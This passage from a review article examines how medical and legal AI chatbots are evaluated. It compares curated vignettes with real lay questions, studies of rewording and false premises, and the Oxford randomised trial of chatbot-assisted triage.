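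In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) ran a similar test on recent chatbots. He deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 HealthBench conversations and gave the shortened conversations to four models, all of which did well on medical exam questions. Two independent clinicians reviewed 50 of the replies. One judged that 52% dealt appropriately with the missing information, for instance by asking about it, and the other judged that 70% did. Most of the remaining replies gave a confident answer as if nothing were missing. The deletions were crude, and Afrasyab counted 14 of the 33 shortened conversations in this sample as still answerable. Among replies to clinical questions that did lack important facts, the clinicians' figures were slightly lower, at 46% and 68%.

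### Disputed and out-of-scope questions

A test designer may want to drop any case on which experts disagree, to get a more reliable reference standard. MYCIN's developers wrote in *The Problem of Evaluation* that if a few cases had caused most of their judges' disagreement, they could have dropped those cases, and the study would then have better separated good prescribers from bad.

Dropping cases on which experts disagree would remove a lot from a modern benchmark such as HealthBench. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* found that physicians disagreed in 22.5% of the judgements it analysed. Missing context and ambiguous phrasing raised disagreement, but genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect, so the dropped cases would tend to be the incomplete and unclear questions that lay users often ask.

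In law, a question may have no settled answer even when all the facts are known. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) collected 500 hard questions from real court cases, each with the facts and both sides' arguments. When asked the same question again, leading models of the time sometimes changed their answer about which party should win. A benchmark limited to settled law would miss this behaviour. A client with such a case needs to hear that it could go either way, but a marking scheme that accepts only the court's decision gives no credit for that advice.

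Designers also remove questions that a system isn't meant to answer. *NitiBench* (Akarajaradwong, Pothavorn and colleagues, 2025) uses real inquiries to Thailand's Revenue Department but leaves out requests for discretionary decisions, such as a later filing deadline. That is sensible for a test of legal reasoning, but taxpayers will still ask a chatbot for more time, and the test can't show whether it would send them to the right office or invent an extension. Accuracy on the remaining questions therefore needs to be reported with the answer rate and some measure of how the system handles other requests.

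### Reusing the same cases

By 1973, MYCIN's developers had run about a hundred cases through the program and changed its rules whenever they found a problem. They then designed a formal evaluation with randomly selected patients, because they thought informal praise was inadequate evidence. They also recommended keeping a library of old cases to check that new rules hadn't made good advice worse. Such a library is useful, but its pass rate is weak evidence of how well the program will advise on new patients, because the developers revise the program until it passes.

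Language models can have the same advantage without anyone intending it. Kopka and colleagues note that published vignettes and their solutions may be in a model's training data, and they recommend writing or collecting new ones. An old test may also stay in use after its questions no longer fairly represent any wider set of cases.

### MYCIN's difficult cases

Yu and colleagues chose ten meningitis cases for their MYCIN study that were varied as well as difficult. Their rules required one to three viral infections and at least one each of tuberculous, fungal and bacterial infection. In six of the ten cases, a smear of the spinal fluid showed no organisms, so the prescribers had to rely on the clinical picture.

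Consecutive or random admissions would have been more typical, but Yu and colleagues thought these might cover too narrow a range of meningitis to test the program or the doctors fully. They also expected the judges would have agreed more often about routine cases. MYCIN's 65% approval is therefore a poor estimate of how specialists would have rated it on an ordinary series of patients, and probably too low.

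The comparison with doctors is more robust because everyone prescribed for the same ten patients, but the selection may still have helped MYCIN. Yu and colleagues attributed its success partly to the fact that a program never leaves out a rare disease. Most of the prescriptions that missed a treatable organism were for the patient with tuberculous meningitis, and the selection rules required a patient from that category. The human prescribers might have made fewer such mistakes on a run of ordinary admissions, and come closer to MYCIN or surpassed it.

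### Curated and real cases compared

Kopka and colleagues tested whether the traditional vignettes give the same results as real cases. They collected 45 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors about their symptoms, and two physicians agreed on the correct disposition for each. Five chatbots, tested in late 2023, did better on the real posts than on the traditional vignettes:

| Correct disposition | Traditional vignettes | Chatbots correct | Real posts | Chatbots correct |
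|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency care | 15 | 66.7% | 2 | 50.0% |
| Non-emergency care | 15 | 88.0% | 30 | 95.3% |
| Self-care | 15 | 18.7% | 13 | 6.2% |
| All cases | 45 | 57.8% | 45 | 67.6% |

(The numbers of real posts in each group follow from the published percentages.)

The mix of cases explains almost all of this improvement. Reweighting the chatbots' results on the traditional vignettes to match the mix of real posts gives an accuracy of 67.0%. The chatbots told nearly everyone to see a doctor, which was right for two-thirds of the real posts. A program that gave every user this advice would have scored 66.7%. The traditional vignettes understated the chatbots' overall accuracy but better exposed their main weakness, which was recommending a doctor too often.

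The scores of twelve symptom checkers also rose, from 48.9% to 67.8%, but the mix of cases explains little of the rise. The checkers did better in all three groups of cases, and reweighting for the mix raises their score only to 52.0%. Their ranking changed too, with Drugs.com falling from first to seventh and Healthwise rising from fifth to first. Laypeople scored about the same on both sets.

Kopka and colleagues also filtered the real posts, rejecting 423 of 526 under their exclusion rules, for example because the writer had given too little detail or had already seen a doctor. In *Statistical refinement of patient-centered case vignettes for digital health research*, Kopka and Feufel (2024) then tried shortening the set by dropping vignettes that didn't help to distinguish good performers from poor ones. With a set 40% smaller, symptom checkers ranked in nearly the same order. The method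 failed for chatbots, partly because every chatbot got the same nine vignettes wrong, and Kopka and Feufel kept the full set. Removing only those nine would have raised the chatbots' average from 67.6% to 84.4% with the same answers.

*Beyond Benchmark Scores* (Kucia and Gawlik, 2026) reports a larger drop for a university chatbot. It compares 1,851 questions that an AI tool generated from the university's documents with 322 questions collected from students. The chatbot's search component put the right page among its top five results for 82% to 90% of the generated questions, depending on its settings, and for 53% to 55% of the students' questions. Differences in topic don't fully explain the gap, which persisted within most of the large topics. The students' questions were also much shorter.

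Kucia and Gawlik could score only 165 of the 322 questions students asked, because the others needed personal or live information or were too vague to match to one page. The system found the right page for about 90 questions, or 28% of the full set. For many of the unscored questions, the system should have asked for details or referred the student elsewhere, but the test didn't measure whether it did.

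The Thai study shows a similar contrast in law and tax. Legal experts wrote 3,730 questions that each depended on one section of the law, while the 50 real tax inquiries involved three sections on average. None of the models did well on the real inquiries, even when Akarajaradwong and colleagues supplied the relevant sections. But people with simple questions have little reason to write to the tax authority, so these inquiries may be harder than the questions the public would ask a chatbot.

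Some comparisons have found that curating test questions makes little difference to scores. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) used questions that doctors had typed into a clinical AI tool during one week in June 2026. The results broadly matched those on HealthBench, and the general-purpose models ranked in much the same order. *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (2026) found that 508 clinician-approved questions were about as difficult as the unfiltered set of 675 they came from. Both studies concern professional tasks, so they don't show that curated questions are a good substitute for questions from the public.

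### Rare cases and real proportions

Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues (2026), in *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation*, examined 18,707 consumer questions from six public health benchmarks. Only 5.5% were about managing chronic disease, which is the main reason for 39% of visits to doctors' offices in the United States. Of all the questions, 4.6% explicitly involved people over 65, and 0.6% included text copied from medical records. Just 73 questions mentioned suicidal thoughts, and 62 of those came from one collection of forum posts.

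Rajkomar and colleagues acknowledge that the audit doesn't show that systems perform worse on these topics. They argue that the benchmarks provide almost no evidence either way. Visits to doctors are also an imperfect guide to what people ask chatbots, since someone with well-controlled diabetes may see a doctor regularly and never have a question for a chatbot. A better comparison would use a sample of actual chatbot conversations.

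Even a representative sample may contain too few emergencies to measure how often the system misses them. If one question in 100 is an emergency, a random sample of 500 will contain about five. Test designers can solve this by including extra emergencies, reporting the results for them separately, and weighting them by their real frequency in the overall score.

In *Generating Population-Linked Case Vignettes From Nationwide Triage Data*, Seidel, Steiger and colleagues (2026) took 50,000 random assessments from Germany's medical on-call service, grouped similar ones by computer, and produced one vignette for each of 514 groups. They excluded groups with fewer than 30 assessments unless every assessment in the group was an emergency. Each vignette is weighted by the number of assessments in its group, so the developer of a symptom checker that fails on a vignette can estimate how many callers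 the failure would affect.

The method has limits. Seidel and colleagues chose to make the vignettes informative, so they contain answers to an average of 4.3 more questions than the assessments they represent. The weights are based on people who contacted an on-call service about something that seemed urgent, so a chatbot's developer would need weights based on the chatbot's own users, who may include many people who would never have called.

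## How members of the public phrase their questions

Even when test cases are well chosen, professional wording can remove much of their difficulty. In one invented case, a doctor might write this vignette:

> A 67-year-old woman has had black, tarry stools for two days and feels light-headed when she stands. She takes apixaban (an anticoagulant) for an irregular heartbeat, and an iron supplement. For the past week she has also taken 400 mg of ibuprofen three times a day for knee pain. How soon does she need medical care?

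The woman herself might type this:

> hi my knee has been awful all week, ibuprofen helps but its upset my stomach. whats the best antacid to take with it? poo has gone dark too but thats just my iron tablets. not sleeping either and went a bit wobbly getting out of the bath, getting old i suppose

She should go to an emergency department at once. Black, tarry stools can be a sign of bleeding in the stomach, which ibuprofen and an anticoagulant make more likely, and the light-headedness may mean that she has lost a lot of blood. Her message leaves out or changes most of the facts that point to this:

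| Vignette | Message | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Takes an anticoagulant | Not mentioned | The fact that makes any bleeding more dangerous |
| Black, tarry stools for two days | "Dark", because of iron tablets | Texture and duration; an assumption takes their place |
| Light-headed when she stands up | "A bit wobbly" once, because of age | The repeated pattern |
| 400 mg of ibuprofen three times a day | Ibuprofen | The dose |
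| Aged 67 | "Getting old" | Her actual age |
| Asks how soon she needs care | Asks which antacid to take | The question that matters |

Iron tablets do darken stools, so her explanation is a reasonable one. She doesn't know that a tarry texture points to blood.

The doctor who wrote the vignette had already asked what other medicines the patient takes and what her stools looked like. The doctor had also left out her poor sleep, separated what she noticed from how she explained it, and replaced her question about antacids with one about urgency. Much of the skill in handling the case lies in those steps, which a system has to take itself if it receives the patient's message. If it receives the vignette, it only has to recognise a well-known danger.

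Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, make this criticism of 60 vignettes that other researchers used to test ChatGPT Health. The vignettes are written in the first person, as if by patients, but they give exact durations and counts of inhaler use, and half include vital signs and laboratory results.

Lawyers do the same kind of work when they take on a client. In *On Wednesdays, We Ask Questions*, Steenhuis and Harvey (2026) recall a woman who told one of them, then a new attorney, that someone was harming her with a voodoo doll. The attorney kept asking questions, learned that a housemate was threatening her with violence, and helped her get a restraining order. A vignette of her case would begin with the threats, and almost any system could then identify the legal problem.

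### What people type

*What's Up, Doc?* (Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues, 2025) provides one of the larger collections of real health questions. It contains about 11,000 conversations, filtered from two public archives of chatbot conversations, in which people seemed to be seeking health information for themselves or someone close to them. The 25,000 user messages average 24 tokens, or roughly 18 English words. The invented vignette above is more than three times that average. In 55% of the conversations, the user sent only one message. Messages asking for information were almost four times as common as any other kind, including those in which people described their own situation.

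People often left out facts they knew. One user asked how to lower a laboratory value and only later added that a clinician had said it was genetic and not something they could change. Paruchuri and colleagues give examples of such omissions but do not count them. Counting them would require deciding which missing facts would have changed the advice for each message, and nobody can tell from a one-message conversation what the user knew. Participants in the randomised trial by Bean and colleagues also sent incomplete messages, but those researchers knew what was missing because they had given the participants the facts.

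A user who asks whether a particular drug will work for their condition is asking a leading question, while one who asks for the best treatment is not. About 23% of messages asking about treatment were leading, and about a third of the conversations that discussed treatment contained at least one leading question. Most leading questions are harmless, since the treatment the user has in mind may well be suitable. Two clinicians reviewed 75 of them. One judged the proposed treatment inappropriate in 26 cases and the other in 28, but they agreed on only 18. Both clinicians therefore objected to the treatment in 24% of the leading questions, and at least one objected in 48%. These shares correspond to roughly 6% and 11% of all messages asking about treatment.

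These figures are approximate. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, selected and labelled the conversations, and a human checker agreed with about 84% of its labels. All the conversations are in English, some are several years old, and some of the users may have been students or researchers. People may also be more guarded when they know their conversation will go into a public archive.

Sambara, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *MedRedFlag*, roughly estimate how often a false assumption is serious enough for a doctor to correct it. They used 33,090 exchanges from the same medical Reddit forum as Ayers and colleagues. GPT-5 compared the question each patient had asked with the one the clinician had in effect answered, and picked out those in which the clinician had rejected an assumption. After further filtering, 1,103 exchanges remained, or 3.3% of the total. When a physician checked 60 of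 the exchanges that GPT-5 had passed over, one also contained a correction. If that rate held for all the exchanges GPT-5 passed over, the share would be nearer 5%. Volunteers writing short replies probably let many smaller misconceptions pass, so both figures are likely to be too low.

There is less evidence on legal questions. Of the 233 chatbot users in the JUSTICE survey, 77 shared their conversations. Several of their requests would not appear in a legal exam. A bailiff had contacted one person about council tax on a home they had left months earlier, and they wanted a script for the phone call. Another asked whether it was normal that their solicitor had checked a building's height on Google Maps. Some described feeling frightened or overwhelmed and wanted reassurance as well as advice. One asked the chatbot to agree that they had a claim for medical negligence.

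JUSTICE doesn't report how many people left out facts or assumed something false, and neither it nor the study by Paruchuri and colleagues counts messages that mix several problems. The 77 people chose which conversations to share and may have withheld the most painful or confused ones. Even so, a panel that rated the answers only for legal accuracy would miss much of what these users wanted.

### Same facts, different wording

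Real messages differ from vignettes in content and style. To isolate style, researchers rewrite a case without changing its facts and see whether the advice changes. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) did this with about 200 cases, some from a Reddit forum and some that GPT-4 had written about cancer patients. They made nine versions of each. Two swapped or removed the patient's gender, two made the language uncertain or "colorful", and the other five added typing errors, extra spaces or exclamation marks, or put everything in lower or upper case. They then tested GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3 and a medical model called Palmyra-Med.

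A model's advice can vary even when the message doesn't, so the researchers subtracted that background variation. Advice on whether to manage the problem at home still changed 7.3 percentage points more often, on average, after a rewrite. Colourful language had the largest effect, at 12.9 points, followed by uncertain language at 9.8. Typing errors added 7.0 points and extra spaces 6.4. Swapping the patient's gender added 7.8, although the researchers had removed cases in which gender was medically relevant. Models also wrongly recommended less care more often after a rewrite, with such errors in the self-care advice rising by 4.1 points. After most of the rewrites, models were more likely to wrongly steer women than men away from seeing a clinician.

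Overall accuracy on these cases did not change, however, which suggests that new mistakes roughly balanced corrections. In a separate test of 1,333 exam-style cases, some of them turned into simulated conversations, the models' diagnoses became about seven points less accurate. A small model, Llama-3-8B, produced the four rewrites that changed gender or tone and also classified all the advice in the main test, so some of the apparent changes in advice may be its mistakes.

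*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, tested five models and ten physicians on rewritten cases. No physician saw two versions of the same case. On the original wording GPT-4o scored 91.7%, slightly above the physicians' 90.5%, even though the physicians' own majority votes were the reference standard. Colourful language cut GPT-4o's score by 10.1 points and Qwen2.5-32B's by 15.9. MedGemma-27B had the lowest score on the original cases but never lost more than 3.6 points, so the model that does best on the original cases isn't necessarily the least affected by rewording.

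A colourful rewrite may change the medical content as well as the tone, so the researchers repeated the analysis using only cases where the physicians' majority advice had stayed the same. On those cases, GPT-4o lost an average of 3.6 points across the four kinds of rewrite, Llama-3.3-70B lost 3.5, and Qwen lost 13.0. The physicians' accuracy barely changed, but the comparison favours them because it included only cases on which most physicians were consistent.

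The errors in the 2026 study lean towards too much care, while the 2025 study emphasised errors towards too little. The studies used different models and measures, so their findings don't contradict each other. But errors in both directions are harder to fix, because a developer can't correct for the style of a question just by making a system more or less cautious.

Neither study tested a model released in 2026. Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested six newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on the 60 ChatGPT Health vignettes. They had each vignette rewritten as a patient's message, with no facts added or removed. They asked the models to answer either in ordinary prose or with one of four letters, which stood for options ranging from staying at home to going to an emergency department. The table shows how often the advice fell within the range the original study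 accepted as correct.

| Wording of the case | Answer as a letter | Answer in prose |
|---|---|---|
| Original vignette | 81.8% | 80.6% |
| Patient-style message | 84.4% | 78.7% |

Patient-style wording raised the score slightly when the models had to choose a letter and lowered it only when they answered in prose, which suggests that they did not misinterpret the wording. Part of the loss probably arose when two other language models judged which of four levels of urgency each prose answer recommended. They disagreed on 11.5% of the patient-style cases. Lay users have to make the same judgement when they read a long answer, so the loss could occur in practice even if the system interpreted the question correctly. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 9.2 points lower on the patient-style version with prose answers than on the original test, while GPT-5.4 and both Gemini models scored no lower.

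This evidence, from 60 triage cases, suggests that style alone has only a small average effect on recent models. But the patient-style messages kept every laboratory value and exact duration from the originals. A second physician also checked the messages, and the researchers replaced 8 of the 60 because they had changed the urgency or content despite instructions not to. Real patients have nobody to check whether their wording understates the problem.

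### False assumptions

A false assumption in a question differs from a typing error because a system can answer the question accurately as asked and still give harmful advice. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cancer-Myth*, noticed this during an ordinary expert panel, in which three cancer specialists rated answers to 25 questions from a cancer charity's website. GPT-4-Turbo's answers averaged 4.13 out of 5, compared with 3.20 for those of the charity's social workers. But the specialists also observed that the models often answered without correcting a patient's misconception, a weakness that the average rating did not reflect.

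To test for this weakness, Zhu and colleagues then collected 994 myths about cancer and had language models write patients' questions that assumed the myths were true. In one, someone asks what to expect now that their 70-year-old mother has advanced lymphoma and friends have told her that no treatment will follow. A model may respond with kind and accurate information about end-of-life care without mentioning that some advanced lymphomas are curable. GPT-5 fully corrected the false assumption in 42.1% of 585 such questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 41.4% and GPT-4o in 5.8%.

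The researchers kept only questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro or Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already failed, so these percentages don't estimate how often patients get misleading answers. The selection makes the test unusually hard and helps to explain GPT-4o's very low score.

Sambara and colleagues used questions that patients had asked. In one typical case, a 67-year-old who takes insulin has a red, injured toe and asks how to remove a splinter. An infected foot is dangerous for someone with diabetes, and she needs a clinician to look at it promptly. The researchers recorded whether each answer challenged the question's false assumption, in this case that she could treat the toe herself. They separately recorded whether the answer went along with the assumption, in this case by explaining how to take the splinter out. An answer could do both. On 100 questions, GPT-5 challenged a false assumption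 88% of the time but went along with one 73% of the time. For Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 78% and 60%.

Models can go along with a misconception even after challenging it. When the researchers told the models exactly which assumptions were false, GPT-5 challenged them every time but still went along with them in 60% of its answers. Claude Opus 4.5 went along with them in 33%. Corrections can also be easy to miss. Physicians looked closely at ten GPT-5 answers that contained a correction, and in three of them it took up no more than 5% of the text.

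The scoring is strict enough that an answer that first sends the woman to a clinician and then describes how to remove a splinter counts as going along with her assumption. She might follow the first instruction and ignore the rest, but nobody tested what readers would do. There is also no fair human baseline, because the researchers selected questions where a clinician had redirected the patient.

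Warning a model about false assumptions can make its other answers worse. Zhu and colleagues optimised a prompt that gave such a warning, and it roughly doubled Gemini 2.5 Pro's success on their test. But with that prompt the model also flagged false assumptions in about a third of 150 questions in which physicians had found none, up from 4%, and did worse on ordinary medical exams. Since most people's questions rest on no serious misconception, such a prompt could easily create more bad answers than it prevented. The newest models in these two studies date from 2025, so how much later ones have improved is uncertain.

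### Asking before answering

An advisory system can ask questions before it gives advice. In the invented case, asking what other medicines she takes would probably reveal the anticoagulant. A test that allows only one message may underrate a system that would have asked. Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that for the four clearest emergencies in their set, 60% of the prose answers made more urgent care depend on something the patient was to check or report. The scoring gave no credit for this, although it might be a sensible way to begin a conversation.

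But systems don't always ask when they should, as Afrasyab's shortened conversations showed, and they may ask the wrong things. Steenhuis and Harvey tested how well FETCH, a tool that matches people with lawyers for the Oregon State Bar, chooses its questions. They wrote 200 short descriptions of legal problems, each with a hidden fact that would change the type of lawyer needed. For example, someone reports a painful knee, and the hidden fact is that they injured it while stocking shelves at work.

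FETCH asked a question that would draw out the hidden fact in 138 of the 200 cases, and then put 90 of those (45% of all cases) in the expected category. The answers corrected 18 wrong classifications and made only 4 right ones wrong, so asking clearly helped. But FETCH didn't always use the answers. It asked a suitable question in 19 of 20 cases that depended on the circumstances of an injury, and reached the expected category in only 5 of them.

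Performance also depended heavily on the subject. FETCH drew out the hidden fact in every drink-driving case and in 19 of 20 landlord-tenant disputes, but in only 2 of 20 domestic violence cases. In one domestic violence case, a person asks how to separate from a partner after many disagreements, and the hidden fact is that the partner has cut off the person's access to money. The opening message gives the system little reason to ask about abuse. Family law specialists therefore recommend asking everyone about it, whatever they say first. Steenhuis and Harvey suggest adding fixed sets of screening questions for such subjects, which would make the tool less dependent on hints.

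Steenhuis and Harvey's test can't show whether people would answer the questions, because a language model checked whether the hidden fact fitted the question and, if it did, the fact went straight into the conversation. A real applicant might misunderstand the question, be too afraid to answer honestly, or leave. Staff at the Oregon State Bar complained that an early version asked for things people had already said and used unexplained abbreviations. Steenhuis and Harvey also cite a 2024 usability study by Pratt of a county court's family-law questionnaire, in which people struggled with legal terms, didn't see why some sensitive questions were included, and sometimes hesitated or lost interest.

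In the health conversations collected by Paruchuri and colleagues, 45% of users sent at least one more message, so many people are willing to continue. But the researchers analysed the users' messages and not the chatbots' replies, so we can't tell from this figure how many people left because a chatbot had asked them something.

If a system asks ten questions and 5% of users give up at each one, only about 60% will reach the end (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60), and the people who leave may include those in the most distress. A system can limit the harm by asking about the most dangerous possibilities first and giving urgent advice as soon as it has grounds to.

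## Randomised experiments with members of the public

Studies of wording show how a system responds to a lay user's message, but not what the user does next. To measure that, researchers give volunteers a description of a problem, randomly assign them to different sources of help and record what they decide.

### The Oxford trial

The most thorough experiment of this kind is the trial by Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford, which Nature Medicine published in February 2026. According to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), the trial's senior author, Adam Mahdi, suspected that neatly worded medical questions were a poor guide to how chatbots work for real patients.

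Between August and October 2024, the researchers recruited 1,298 British adults through Prolific, a company that finds paid participants for research. They balanced the groups so that each resembled the national population. Three groups used a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+. Command R+ searches the internet before answering. Members of a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's.

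Each participant worked through up to two of ten scenarios, which gave 600 responses per group. The problems ranged from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a life-threatening bleed around the brain. In the haemorrhage scenario, the participant played a 20-year-old student who suddenly got a very severe headache at the cinema. Every scenario also described the person's lifestyle and medical history, including some irrelevant facts, so participants had to work out which facts mattered.

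Participants then chose which health service they needed from five options: self-care, a routine appointment with a general practitioner, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. They were also asked to name all the medical conditions they had considered relevant to that choice.

Three doctors set the reference standard for the first question by revising each scenario until they all agreed on the best disposition. For the second, four other doctors read the scenarios without knowing the intended answers and listed possible diagnoses. The researchers combined the four lists and marked participants correct if they named any condition on the combined list.

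### From the model's knowledge to the user's answer

The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, with no human user involved. This table compares those results with what happened when people used the same models:

| Measure | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one while talking to a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
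| User lists one in the final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right disposition | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| User chooses the right disposition | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% |

Averaged over the three models, the chatbots identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when tested alone and mentioned one in 68.6% of conversations with users, but users named one in their final answer in fewer than 34.5% of cases. About 26 percentage points are lost before the chatbot mentions a relevant condition, and at least another 34 are lost afterwards. The later loss is a failure of uptake, because the right condition was on the user's screen. At most about half of the conversations that contained a relevant condition led to a correct final answer, and the true share may be lower, since some users may have thought of a condition that the chatbot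 never raised.

*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites the trial as evidence that benchmarks skip the stage where a patient turns a vague worry into a clear question. The figures only partly support this, because more than half of the loss came after that stage.

Users had trouble choosing among the chatbots' suggestions. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were on the doctors' lists. Users listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct. Picking at random from the chatbots' suggestions would have been right about 34% of the time, so the users' judgement added very little.

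The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. Chatbot users succeeded at most 34.5% of the time, which implies a rate of at most about 48% for the control group. The control group was also more likely to name a condition from the doctors' list of dangerous "red flag" possibilities.

No group of chatbot users differed significantly from the control group on disposition. About 43% of all responses were correct. With 600 responses per group, the margin of error for comparing two groups is nearly plus or minus six percentage points, so a small benefit or a small harm remains possible. People in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

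Bean and colleagues go further on their project's website, writing that people are "better off using online searches or their own judgment". That fits the results for naming conditions but not those for disposition. Disposition matters more, because a person with a bleed around the brain who goes straight to hospital doesn't need to know the diagnosis. The gap between model and user was also much smaller for disposition. It was roughly 20 points for GPT-4o, and for Llama 3 it was small enough that it could be due to chance.

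### Strict scoring and healthy volunteers

The scoring of dispositions was strict, so someone who chose the emergency department when the doctors had chosen urgent primary care scored the same as someone who chose to stay at home. The doctors who set the standard had also written the scenarios, and the four independent doctors supplied diagnoses but not dispositions. As a result, nobody knows how often another doctor, reading the same text for the first time, would have chosen the official answer. If that figure were 75%, the models' 56.3% would look much better. But the same standard applied to every group, so it can't explain why chatbot users did no better than the control group.

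The scoring of conditions was more generous, since one match was enough. A computer compared the wording and allowed for misspellings. To check this, the researchers scored 200 answers by hand, and their scores almost always agreed with the computer's.

The participants received £2.25 each and weren't ill, so they had little reason to persist with a confusing conversation, unlike someone with a terrifying headache. A real patient can also answer follow-up questions from experience, including ones a written scenario doesn't cover. These differences may have made the chatbot users do worse than real patients would. But the participants had some advantages over real patients, since they received their symptoms and medical history in clear written English and didn't have to think while in pain. The control group was just as healthy and received the same payment, so low motivation explains its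 better results only if talking to a chatbot takes more effort than searching the web.

Lack of medical training can't fully explain poor uptake either. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which doctors with a language model solved diagnostic problems only marginally better than doctors without one, and worse than the model did alone.

### What went wrong in the conversations

The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the information needed. Seven of those users mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or because the chatbot asked, and nine did not. In one conversation based on the gallstones scenario, the user never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, all of which could have pointed to the diagnosis.

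The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, a model made a correct suggestion and then added wrong ones when the user gave more details. In two others, a model wrote almost entirely about a single term that was not central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". In one conversation, a model recommended that a participant in Britain call both an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency line.

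In the most striking example, two people described the haemorrhage scenario to GPT-4o in very similar words. Both reported a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. The model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Only the second person wrote that the headache had come on suddenly, which is a classic sign of this kind of bleed, although Bean and colleagues present the different responses as inconsistency. The first person's message still contained enough to justify urgent care, since meningitis can cause all three symptoms and is on the doctors' list for the scenario. The failure in the first case was therefore partly the user's omission and partly the model's poor advice.

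Some users used the chatbots well. One, playing a patient with pain from a kidney stone, noticed that Llama 3 had misinterpreted the symptoms and guided it back to the right answer. Another withheld information to check the chatbot's suggestions against it later. Others asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which gave the model little opportunity to mention anything else. One user explained their decision by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

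Thirty conversations out of 1,800 are too few to show how common each kind of failure was, but they do show that there were several kinds and that neither better models nor better-informed users would remove them all.

The loss of information at the start may be the easiest part to reduce. *SymptomAI* (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 people to discuss their own symptoms with one of five AI agents. Agents that conducted a dedicated interview diagnosed conditions more accurately than a chatbot that let the user lead.

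### Exam questions and simulated users as predictors

Bean and colleagues then checked whether a developer could have predicted these results from two cheaper tests. For the first, they selected 236 questions on the conditions in their scenarios from MedQA, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. They compared each model's score on a topic with its users' success on the matching scenario.

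The exam scores were higher than the users' results in 56 of 60 comparisons, and the two were largely unrelated. On several topics, a model scored above 80% in the exam while fewer than 20% of its users succeeded. Some of this mismatch may be statistical noise, since the exam had only six questions on tinnitus and ten on subarachnoid haemorrhage. But noise wouldn't make the exam scores higher in nearly every comparison.

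For the second test, the researchers replaced the human participants with simulated users. They told GPT-4o to play a patient with no medical knowledge, gave it a scenario and had it consult one of the three chatbots before answering the same two questions. They repeated this ten times for each model and scenario, for a total of 300 conversations.

The simulated users chose the right disposition 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, both well above the rates for human users. The models alone had named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time, so the simulation showed a drop, but it was only a little over half the drop seen with human users. On disposition the simulation showed no drop, because the simulated users did about as well as the models alone.

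A test that gives everyone too high a score could still be useful if it showed which scenarios people would find hard. The researchers measured this with the slope of a line relating simulated to human scores across the ten scenarios. A slope of 1 would mean that when simulated users scored ten points higher on one scenario than another, people also scored ten points higher on average. If the slope were 0, the simulated scores would not help predict which scenarios people found hard.

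| Model | Slope for disposition | Slope for conditions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 ± 0.25 | −0.01 ± 0.34 |
| Llama 3 | 0.31 ± 0.31 | −0.17 ± 0.29 |
| Command R+ | 0.20 ± 0.38 | −0.01 ± 0.51 |

The simulated users' scores tracked human scores weakly for disposition and not at all for conditions. The margins of error are wide because each line is based on only ten scenarios. Simulated users also varied far less than people did: in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated users chose the right disposition or none did. The researchers gave every simulated user the same short instructions, so the result applies to that method. A simulation built from real users' habits might do better.

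The trial tested exam questions and simulated users, but no doctors rated the quality of the chatbots' replies, so it provides no direct evidence on whether panel ratings predict what users do. The closest equivalent is the models' accuracy on complete scenarios, which resembles a panel marking answers to vignettes. Llama 3 was the best of the three models at naming conditions alone. Command R+ was the worst, but it mentioned relevant conditions most often in conversation. Even so, Command R+ users listed the fewest relevant conditions. The margins of error overlap, so these reversals may not be reliable, but a developer could not have used either accuracy alone or mentions in conversation to choose the model that would work best with people.

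Other researchers have since rated some of the transcripts. For *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026), two raters scored the chatbots' conversational skills in the longest conversations from two of the scenarios, without knowing which model the participant had used or how they had fared. The raters sometimes interpreted the same behaviour very differently. For example, one took a model's failure to respond as a technical fault, while the other took it as hostility.

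Participants' opinions were no better a guide to success. After the trial, people who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to recommend chatbots to friends and family for medical purposes, although they had done no better on disposition and worse on conditions.

### Newer models

The most obvious objection to applying the Oxford trial's results today is that all three of its models are long out of date. Bean and colleagues accept that newer models would probably do better on medical benchmarks, but say it is unclear whether users would benefit.

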